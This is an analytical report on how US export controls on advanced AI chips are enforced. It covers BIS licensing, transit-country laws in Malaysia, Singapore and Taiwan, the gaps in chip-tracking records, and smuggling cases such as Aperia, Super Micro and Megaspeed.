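To detect chips that move without permission, BIS depends on other sources, which Feldgoise told Tavenner are trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary self-disclosures and end-use checks. A company that discloses its own violation can expect a smaller penalty, which encourages large manufacturers to report paperwork errors but gives smugglers little reason to come forward. Feldgoise said the aim was to find and break up large smuggling rings, since stopping every shipment would be impossible.

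Of these routes, only end-use checks routinely send an official to see the hardware in person. BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence, to see whether the buyer exists and is suitable, and others after delivery, to see whether the goods arrived. It needs the host government's cooperation to carry them out. Since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes buying US goods harder. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List.

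BIS has few people for this work. In 2023 it completed about 1,500 checks worldwide, covering every kind of controlled product from machine tools to aircraft parts. It had roughly a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia. Staffing may have grown since, but the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand have added a great deal of work in that region. Some members of Congress want the chips to report their own locations, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes an attempt to put such a requirement into the 2027 defence bill.

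### The H200 licences and the empty office

Every legal H200 sale to China needs a license application, so these sales show how well licensing works when BIS does receive one. The January 2026 policy allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. The H200 qualifies, with the same TPP as the H100 (15,800), but Nvidia's newer B200 does not because its TPP is about 36,000.

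Besides the volume limit and laboratory tests, BIS requires the exporter to show that production for China will not take manufacturing capacity away from US customers. The Chinese recipient must also use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026), so BIS relies on a company in China to screen its Chinese customers.

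Under this policy, BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). That is more than 17 times the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland or India over three years, though the AMD chips may not match an H100.

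Very few of the approved H200s seem to have reached China. The committee's records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Roll Call notes that, according to Nvidia's accounts, H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. An analyst who counted licensed chips as delivered would therefore greatly overestimate China's compute.

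There are also doubts about how carefully BIS checked the buyers. Three people with knowledge of the matter said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November 2026, several news outlets reported that New Matrix, one of the approved companies, had an empty office. The reports all trace back to a New York Times investigation published on 7 November. In a Turkish edition that carries the original bylines, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) describe visiting the company's registered address in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. They found a bare grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should have been. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), published in Singapore by The Business Times,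 adds that the building's directory does not list New Matrix.

The Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to build H200s into AI servers. New Matrix was therefore an assembler, and another company might have ended up running the servers. It was only 17 months old. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), a summary published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, adds that the park's property managers had no record of the company and that Chinese company filings link its owner to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. Later reports named the fund as Wise Road.

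Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front for companies connected to the fund, but no government has confirmed this. The empty building does not prove that New Matrix is a sham, because companies sometimes register at addresses where they do not work. The investigation also does not show that New Matrix received any chips, let alone diverted them. It does give good reason to doubt that anyone from BIS visited the address before approving the company, or that a visit would have been a useful check.

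The affiliates rule would have covered New Matrix only if listed companies owned at least half of it, and a link between its owner and the fund may fall well short of that. 彭 adds that New Matrix was not the first such case, since the New York Times had raised questions in September about Maginfra, another company with US approval.

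## What do the countries that chips pass through control themselves?

Only local authorities, not US officials, can search a warehouse in Malaysia or seize a server at Singapore's airport, and they act under their own laws. In much of Asia, the relevant laws require companies to get a permit for goods that could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, or a missile to carry one. Shipping an AI server to an internet company in Shenzhen may break US law without breaking these local laws.

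The United States has been asking Asian governments to track chip shipments more closely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Singapore warns companies about using it to circumvent other nations chip export* (2025). How much these governments can do depends on the law they apply, what companies must declare to them, what they may inspect and what information they exchange with Washington.

### Malaysia

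Malaysia controls sensitive exports through its Strategic Trade Act 2010. On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance US AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia to another country, would need a permit under the Act. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* (2025), the ministry said this would close gaps while it considered adding the chips to the Act's list of controlled items. The permit requirement covers bare chips, computers and circuit boards that contain them, and some encryption equipment, under codes that closely resemble the US ones.

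It is less clear when the duty applies. The ministry based it on section 12 of the Act, a "catch-all" clause for goods not on the list. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the clause applies where someone knows or reasonably believes that the goods may be used in connection with weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* similarly says that an exporter must give the 30-day advance notice if it "knows or believes" that the chips may be put to a restricted use.

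The ministry's announcement was broader and said that all such exports would need a permit. On that reading, a reseller in Johor must apply before sending any AI server abroad. On the narrower reading, it must apply only if it has some reason to suspect a weapons programme, and a reseller with a commercial customer in China could say it had no such suspicion. If the ministry prosecuted someone with a plausible civilian buyer, a Malaysian court would have to decide which reading is right.

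Companies have to declare much less when chips arrive. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and its data centres do not have to tell the government who their end users are, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). Nvidia, however, requires its cloud partners in Malaysia to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer.

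After the US investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips, became front-page news, the Malaysian ministry said on 13 November 2026 that it was checking with customs whether any chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and whether they had left legally. The permit requirement was by then 16 months old, so if exporters had been applying as the ministry intended, its own files should have answered much of the question. On 19 November a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs and other agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

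Officials can visit data centres, and the ministry describes these visits as regular monitoring of the sector. It said a visit to a site where Megaspeed's Malaysian arm rents space does not clear the company.

On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's advanced chips into the country. He told parliament that officials could not enforce the US rules when "we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Malaysia has also told the operators of its 117 approved data-centre projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with Megaspeed or six related firms.

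The US government may not have a complete list to give, since sales to Malaysian-owned buyers did not normally need a US licence before 19 November 2026. Nvidia and the server makers probably know more than either government. Malaysia could also collect the names itself by requiring importers or data centres to report them, and US rules would not prevent this.

### Singapore

Singapore's export law follows the main multilateral control regimes and United Nations sanctions, according to Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025). It does not include controls that the United States imposes alone. According to Singapore Customs' slides for traders, a company needs a permit for goods outside the official list if customs has told it, or if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that the goods are meant for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them.

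Singapore's declaration rules are more useful for tracking chips. A trader applying for a permit must state the country of final destination. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Singapore Issues Advisory on Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and AI Technologies* notes that copying the buyer's address from the invoice is not enough. Customs officers can examine and seize goods, enter and search premises, access computers and make arrests, according to Legal Wires' summary of the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. An inaccurate or misleading declaration can be an offence even when the goods are legal.

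These powers apply to goods that come through Singapore, and most of the chips sold to Singapore companies do not. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 figures in which Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but only 1 percent of chips in use. The rest appear in the accounts of companies in Singapore but are shipped directly between other countries, for example from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia, without passing through Singapore customs.

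### The Singapore fraud case

With no ban to enforce, prosecutors in Singapore have instead charged people with lying to their suppliers. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations (Reed Smith, *Singapore targets businesses and individuals violating or circumventing other countries export controls*), and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. At a hearing in March, prosecutors put the value of the alleged offences at more than US$390 million.

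The main accused work for the Aperia group of companies. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 they told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. According to Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*, prosecutors alleged in the original charges that two of them also promised Dell and Super Micro not to pass the servers to unauthorised third parties. The servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and it is not publicly known where they went next. The authorities have said only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips and were most likely subject to US export controls.

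Under these charges, prosecutors have to show that the accused deceived the server makers about the end user. The advantage is that they do not have to prove that a chip reached China or ask a Singapore court to apply US law. But they could not bring this kind of case if a company told its supplier the truth, or if the supplier never asked.

The case has grown since 2025:

| Date | What happened |
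| --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Aperia's chief executive Alan Wei, its head of sales Aaron Woon, and Li Ming, who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, are charged with fraud |
| April 2026 | Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, is charged with fraud |
| July 2026 | Four companies are charged, and the four people face further charges, including money laundering for the three from Aperia |
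| November 2026 | A fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, faces 41 charges over servers bought from Aperia |

In July, police also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026). The charges against Shi concern 917 servers that two companies bought from Aperia in 41 transactions (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). If each server held eight GPUs, a common arrangement, that would be about 7,300 chips. Police say Shi had reason to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud.

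Five people and six companies now face charges. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), and police have announced no convictions. So no court has yet decided whether this kind of false end-user statement is fraud under Singapore law. Each fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, a more serious threat to someone living in Singapore than being put on a US blacklist.

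The investigation began with an anonymous tip, not with a customs inspection or a request from Washington.

### What Singapore and Washington tell each other

Singapore and the United States shared little information while both were investigating Megaspeed. *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that, according to the US Commerce and Justice departments, the US investigation started in 2024. *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026) explains that Singapore opened its own in February 2025 and did not know that the Americans were interested in the company until the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out an end-use check there on 24 June. The check was voluntary and required the company's consent.

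The companies had declared Malaysia as the destination. To check whether the servers had gone on somewhere else, Singapore's police then needed records held in other countries, including those of Super Micro, the US server maker. The ministry says that Super Micro gave limited cooperation, and that Singapore raised this with US authorities in July 2025 and repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times from September. By November 2026 it had still received little.

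That is Singapore's account, given while American politicians were criticising the country over the case. US investigators may have had reasons to withhold material, such as a criminal case of their own. But Singapore's police were asking for a US company's records to investigate the suspected diversion of servers subject to US export controls, and it is hard to see what the US gained if the police did not get those records.

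On 17 November 2026 Singapore and the US agreed to work on practical arrangements for giving trusted users in Singapore access to US technology. A week later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore was working with the US administration on sharing information and on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong, 2026, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, The Straits Times). He also said that Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up.

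### Taiwan

Taiwan is better placed to see chips when they are first shipped, because TSMC makes most of them there and Taiwanese companies build many of the servers. Its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", a list that largely follows the European Union's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The exporter must state the end user and end use truthfully, and needs permission to change them.

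Taiwan also lists foreign companies that its exporters may not supply without approval. In June 2025 the trade authority added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, which were already on the US Entity List. An unapproved shipment of listed goods to Huawei therefore breaks Taiwanese as well as American law, and Taiwanese prosecutors can act on it under their own law. Singapore's prosecutors have no equivalent basis for action, because Singapore relies on UN sanctions and multilateral regimes.

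The permit works only if the customer named on it is the real end user. If a server maker declares a distributor's customer in Malaysia in good faith, Taiwan has a record of an apparently proper sale, but its officials cannot inspect the Malaysian site to see what happened to the servers. A listed buyer can also evade the controls by setting up a new firm, as it can with the US Entity List.

### The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

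In the Gulf, the main controls are the terms of the purchase. Selling advanced chips to either country requires a US licence, and both governments want very large numbers of them, so the US government has been able to set conditions before the chips arrive.

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the Emirates had committed to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, with protections against diversion. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would allow the country to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company.

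The Commerce Department approved much smaller numbers at first. In November 2025 it authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", with BIS monitoring compliance. If a GB300 counts as one GPU, its 8-bit speed is at least that of a B200, so each company could buy roughly 80,000 H100e. That is more than the abandoned Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country.

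The department's announcement did not say what G42 and Humain must report or how often. They report to the US government as a condition of their licences, whereas a Malaysian exporter notifies its own ministry. If the reports are late or wrong, the department can hold back the next batch of chips, so a company that expects to order hundreds of thousands more has a strong reason to comply.

G42 had already made similar concessions. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the two companies gave the US and Emirati governments assurances about how they would handle the technology. These promises cover only named companies and the chips they buy under licence. They do little about a small trading firm in Dubai that buys servers from a reseller elsewhere. To control that trade, the Emirates would have to rely on its own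 customs service and non-proliferation law.

### Thailand, Vietnam, India and Hong Kong

Thailand has had a law on trade in weapons-related goods since 2019, with a catch-all clause like those in Malaysia and Singapore. The US rule of November 2026 may change more there than Thai law does. According to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026), the exemption for US-owned buyers will probably give American cloud companies an advantage over others in the country. If those companies gain market share, more of Thailand's chips will belong to operators that the US government can regulate directly. Vietnam issued a decree on strategic trade control in October 2025, which also mainly covers weapons of mass destruction.

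India has a list of controlled dual-use goods but does not apply other countries' unilateral sanctions. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had sent more than 1,100 Dell servers to Russia that year, worth about $300 million. The server model can hold Nvidia's H100 chips. Reporters found the shipments, which nobody had needed to hide from Indian customs, in trade data.

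Hong Kong licenses both imports and exports of strategic goods, which on paper is stricter than Malaysia's system. However, its government enforces UN sanctions but not US ones. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export-control purposes, as Morrison Foerster notes, so a server that arrives there without a US licence has already been diverted, even if Hong Kong licensed the import.

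### Why a government helps, or does not

The reason Singapore gives most often for not enforcing US export controls is that a state enforces its own laws, and it had no say in making American ones. Customs officers who seized a shipment that was legal under local law to please a foreign government could also face a claim in their own courts. Singapore is still willing to let US officials do the checking, and its ministries said in April 2025 that companies using the country to get around other nations' laws could face "legal, operational and reputational consequences".

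Malaysia has more money at stake. Teoh reports that data centres accounted for RM95.8 billion, or 43.9 percent, of the investments approved in the first half of 2026. In 2021 they made up 0.4 percent. People in the industry estimate that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Strict inspections could drive away some of those customers.

But losing access to US chips would be worse for the same data centres. By mid-November banks had paused about half of the financing for planned projects while they waited to see what Washington would do. One investment banker told Teoh that no lender would lend to a company once the United States began to investigate it. Morrison Foerster report that operators already providing significant compute to Chinese companies must obtain a US licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, or "face future export restrictions".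 A single medium-sized Chinese tenant could be enough to exceed the threshold.

Malaysia's government has accepted some of the US demands. It has told data centres to comply, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has accepted the rule for American companies. But he rejects limits on investors from other countries and says Malaysia will not agree to terms that stop Chinese companies from investing or making chips there, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Malaysia has a large trade with both the United States and China to protect, and its semiconductor trade with the United States alone is worth RM233 billion.

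Even a government that is willing to act may not know which companies or shipments to investigate. On 10 November Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. By then, US investigators had been looking into the parent company for about two years. Customs services have limited staff, who mostly look for drugs, weapons and unpaid duty. A crate of AI servers looks like a crate of ordinary ones, so officers need a tip or an accurate declaration to identify it, and smugglers are unlikely to provide either.

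### A permit at the border or a report of installed chips

Malaysia's permit applies when a chip leaves the country. The alternative is to require data centres to report which chips they have installed, and to update the report when chips arrive, leave or change hands. Each measure might catch things that the other would miss.

| What happens | Export permit | Report of installed chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
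| A reseller declares AI servers as ordinary computers and ships them to China | Misses it unless customs opens the crate | Misses it if no data centre ever installed them |
| A data centre removes servers and smuggles them out | Misses it | Shows a gap, if the operator reports honestly or an inspector counts |
| One company sells installed servers to another in the same building | Misses it | Shows it |
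| A Chinese company rents the servers over a network | Misses it | Misses it unless operators must name their customers |
| A company in Singapore buys servers that go directly from Taiwan to Malaysia | Singapore has nothing to inspect | Malaysia sees them once they are installed |

The clear advantage of a permit is that an official can stop the shipment. With an inventory, the authorities may discover a loss months later, when the chips are already in China. A reporting duty also costs more to run, because it needs serial numbers and inspectors who can check them on site. Operators will also worry about who else can read the list.

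The two are worth more together, since officials can then compare them. Suppose that 10,000 AI servers enter Malaysia in a year, exporters obtain permits to send 600 out again, and data centres report installing 9,100:

10,000 − 600 − 9,100 = 300 servers unaccounted for

Some of the 300 might be in a warehouse or with a company too small to report, and some might be in China. An investigator would at least know there was something to look for. Malaysia's special rules for AI chips produce only the second of these numbers. The list Johari has requested from Washington would help with the first, although importers' names alone would not show how many servers each received.

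## Where do the records of a chip's journey break off?

Someone records almost every step of an AI chip's journey. Nvidia issues an invoice, customs officers on both sides of a border register the shipment, and data centre staff note which rack the server went into. But different organisations keep these records for different purposes, and few of them identify the individual chip. An official trying to follow one chip from the factory to its user would have to match each record to the next, often without a serial number or any other detail that appears in both.

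| Record | Who keeps it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker's invoice | Nvidia | The direct customer and the billing address | Every later sale |
| Customs declaration | Each country's customs service | Sender, recipient, value and tariff code | Usually the chip model, and anything after the border |
| Reseller's sales file | The reseller | The next buyer and what that buyer promised | Whether the buyer told the truth |
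| US licence file | BIS | The proposed end user | Sales that needed no licence |
| Data-centre inventory | The operator | Servers installed on site | Servers that never arrived |
| Chinese procurement notice | Public bodies in China | Product, price and supplier | How and when the chip entered China |

### Billing and delivery

In Nvidia's 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January 2025, $23.7 billion, or 18 percent of its revenue, came from customers billed in Singapore. Products shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent of revenue. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) takes both figures from the company's annual report.

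If $23.7 billion is 18 percent of total revenue, the total was about $131 billion, and 2 percent of that is $2.6 billion. So at least $21 billion worth of products went somewhere other than the country on the bill.

Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". A multinational with one purchasing office for Asia would produce this pattern, and so would a diverted server. Nobody could tell the two apart from the accounts, so the pattern is not evidence of smuggling.

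Nvidia has since switched to counting revenue by the country where the customer has its headquarters. This is more useful for export controls in one respect, because a Chinese headquarters or parent company can by itself create a licence requirement. But it is no better for locating the chips. An American cloud company's purchase for a data centre in Johor now counts as American revenue, and a sale to a Taiwanese server maker counts as Taiwanese wherever the finished server goes. Nvidia acknowledges in its latest annual report that "the end customer and shipping location may be different".

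Nvidia presumably has delivery addresses for what it ships itself, which would be more useful than either published breakdown. But many of its direct customers are server makers and distributors, so the address will often be a factory or warehouse.

### What customs data can show

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes whose first six digits are the same in nearly every country. Its heading 8471 covers "automatic data-processing machines", which include laptops, ordinary office servers and servers with eight H100s. Boards and other computer parts fall under a second heading, and loose chips fall under a third. A GPU can therefore change category twice, once when a manufacturer mounts it on a board and again when the board goes into a server.

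BIS identifies advanced chips with the codes 3A090 and 4A090, but these are export-control codes and do not appear in ordinary trade statistics. Most large trading countries charge no duty on computers, so their customs services have had little financial reason to distinguish one kind from another.

An analyst can still look for shipments unusually expensive for their weight, or search the free-text description that a trader enters beside the code. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group of open-source investigators, used trade data to identify six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. The same data showed Vietnam receiving A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch by way of Taiwan, a small example of goods arriving from a country other than the seller's.

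This kind of search finds only shipments whose paperwork names the chip. It misses those a trader labels "computer equipment", whether out of habit or to hide something. The sample is therefore skewed towards people who saw no reason to be vague, perhaps because no law in their own country forbade the sale. The search is also limited to countries whose shipment records researchers can get. Some countries' records reach commercial databases, but other countries publish monthly totals at most.

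A customs declaration covers only one leg of the journey, even if it describes the goods perfectly. Taiwan records a server leaving for Malaysia and Malaysia records a server arriving, but the two records are in separate systems, and customs declarations do not normally include the serial numbers of the chips inside. If the server leaves Malaysia six months later, an official would struggle to show that it was the one that came from Taiwan.

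### What each seller knows

According to Tom's Hardware, a manufacturer could keep track of its immediate customers and perhaps the companies they sell to, but following every product to its end user would be prohibitively expensive and might drive away legitimate clients. Companies that make this argument have some self-interest in it, since they profit from the sales, but it accurately describes how resale works. A distributor has no duty to show Nvidia its customer list and has good reason not to, because Nvidia or a rival distributor could use the list to take its customers.

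Sellers deal with this by asking the buyer to name an end user and promise not to pass the goods on, and each seller files the statement it receives. BIS expects exporters to look further down the chain and has published warning signs for resellers and distributors. But C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks through public records, judges in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) that gaps in enforcement remain.

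The company named in the file may also exist only for the sale. In a Florida case that Fortune (2026) describes, prosecutors alleged that two men set up a fake property company in Tampa as a front for sending Nvidia GPUs to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100s were shipped to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one with ten supercomputers containing H100s and the other with 50 H200s. The seller of the 400 A100s therefore had a named customer with a US address.

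### Nobody keeps the list

No public authority has a current list of advanced AI chips and where they are. In 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that BIS track chips after export, and Georgetown researchers later recommended the same. Malaysia has asked the US government for the names of Malaysia's own importers, which suggests that host governments are no better informed.

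BIS will learn about more sales under the November 2026 rule. But a licence file records what a company plans to do, which may not happen. Most of the H200 approvals for China, for example, never led to a delivery. To turn licence files into a list of where chips are, BIS would also need reports of each arrival, resale and scrapped server.

Without a list, nobody receives an alert when a chip goes missing. Discrepancies have emerged when someone compared two records that no one had compared before, or when investigators obtained private messages.

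### Fifty shipments and 56 chips

On 9 September, C4ADS (2026) published the results of the broadest recent search of public records. The search used Chinese government records, company filings and trade data from Southeast Asia.

C4ADS identified 50 export shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs in the trade data that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, or roughly $270,000 on average. That is close to the price of a single AI server, so a typical shipment may have been one machine or a few boards.

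C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention by name, so it must be right to conclude that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", although the study cannot show by how much. Any one shipment may have been wrongly described or going back for repair, but those explanations are less convincing for 50 shipments that follow a consistent pattern. Still, no court has examined the shipments, so "diverted" is C4ADS's conclusion from the paperwork.

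The second finding comes from buyers' records. Chinese universities and research institutes publish many of their purchasing contracts, and C4ADS reviewed those from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that institutions in Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen, Kunming, Changchun and Nanjing had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips, worth 11.9 million renminbi ($1.7 million). The chips were often single lines in large orders for many products, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale.

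One contract shows how much detail is available. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, bought four A100s for what it called a "refined communications management platform". The supplier was a subsidiary of Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology conglomerate with links to the state. As of June 2026, Nvidia had not authorised that subsidiary as a distributor.

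These contracts are good evidence that the chips are in China but weaker evidence of smuggling, because they do not show when the chips arrived. Nvidia could sell the A100 in China until 2022 and a slower version, the A800, until October 2023. An A100 that a reseller delivered in 2025 might have entered China illegally the month before, or legally four years earlier and then sat in a warehouse or another customer's server. Contracts for newer models such as the H200 would be stronger evidence of smuggling.

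The examples that C4ADS prints also vary in strength as evidence. Besides the four A100s, they include a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded, for two A800s and ten gaming cards. A contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University lists an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server but no AI chip, and the entry for Minzu University names only a "facial recognition server".

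C4ADS had done similar work in 2024, when it reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation and reported that some of the buyers were on the US Entity List. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted chips, and records of the company sending out similar hardware. Anyone with access to the trade data could therefore have seen this route two years before Malaysia and Vietnam became a subject of Senate hearings.

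### The Super Micro case

Public records pick up small sales. The largest criminal case so far concerns servers whose paperwork looked normal.

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men connected with Super Micro, the US server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The buyer on paper was a Southeast Asian company identified in the indictment only as "Company-1". Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes the alleged route. Workers often assembled the servers in the United States, and Super Micro shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. Brokers working with the defendants then allegedly sent them to the real customers in China.

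The $2.5 billion in the case is the value of the servers that Super Micro sold to Company-1. Prosecutors say that most of what Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but they give a dollar figure for only one period. According to the Justice Department, servers worth at least about $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion, and nearly 40 times what C4ADS found in three years of trade data. Epoch AI assumes in its model that China received between half and all of the $2.5 billion.

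Super Micro's compliance staff went to inspect the servers at the sites where its customer, Company-1, was supposed to be storing them. Prosecutors say the defendants had prepared thousands of non-working replicas for these visits and falsified records. If so, Super Micro's sales file named the wrong end user, and its inspection reports wrongly confirmed that Company-1 had the servers.

According to the indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, Company-1 "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying. Anyone who compared its orders with its floor space and power supply could have seen this mismatch, which is one of the warning signs that BIS listed in May 2025. Epoch AI also notes that BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to Company-1 long before prosecutors made the allegations public, so officials already had some suspicion.

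Most of the evidence prosecutors have released is the kind that only an investigation with legal powers can obtain, such as surveillance images and text messages between the accused. The Justice Department says two of the images show one of the defendants and a broker preparing the dummy servers.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man to the case and linked it to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. According to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shuwei Shao used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China. Farrell (2026) reports in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* that prosecutors accuse Super Micro's co-founder of telling a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company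 and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

| Person | Role, according to prosecutors | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw | Co-founder of Super Micro | Has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang | Super Micro sales manager in Taiwan | Fugitive |
| Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | Outside broker | Has pleaded guilty; sentencing due in September 2027 |
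| Shuwei "Sam" Shao | Head of a Chinese electronics company | Fugitive |

Sun's guilty plea in October is the case's only result so far. He admitted to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States and defraud the country, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His admission makes it hard to dispute that a scheme existed, but it does not prove what the other three did or the value of what arrived in China. The Justice Department wrote in the heading of its December announcement that the defendants "unlawfully diverted" the technology, but no jury has heard the evidence.

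Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August that its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, had earlier told stakeholders that the individuals had deceived the company. That may well be true of its compliance team, but it is harder to say of the company as a whole, because one of the accused co-founded it and sat on its board.

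### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000

The Megaspeed affair began with a subtraction. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, the company imported Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia, which inspected its data centres, catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000. Both figures come from a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI quotes:

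136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for

The missing hardware makes up 37 percent of the imports, and Epoch AI puts its value at about $1.7 billion. According to Tom's Hardware, US officials had noticed a similar mismatch between the number of chips imported and the capacity of the data centres that Megaspeed had disclosed.

Such a gap could have several innocent explanations. The import figure accumulates until November 2025, while an inspection describes a site on one day, so any chips that arrived after the inspection would appear only in the import figure. Servers might have been in storage, since new data centres often wait months for power. Nvidia could catalogue only what it was shown, and Megaspeed might have had equipment at other sites. Megaspeed might also have resold servers to another company in Malaysia, which was generally legal at the time. Finally, Nvidia's figure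 involves converting racks into GPUs, and the import figure depends on shipment records with the weaknesses described above.

Counting errors and spare parts could explain a few thousand missing GPUs, but are unlikely to explain 50,000. Storage is a better explanation for a gap of that size, although it would be expensive for Megaspeed because AI chips lose value quickly and earn nothing while unused. This explanation would be easy to check if the company opened its warehouse. Epoch AI's model includes zero in its range for how many of the missing chips were diverted, which is reasonable because the gap has more than one possible cause.

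US investigators want to know whether Megaspeed moved chips to China without a licence and whether the company is in practice Chinese despite its registration in Singapore, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The second question could matter more, because if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, every unlicensed sale of advanced chips to it since October 2023 was potentially a violation. That includes the sales of the 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found where they were supposed to be.

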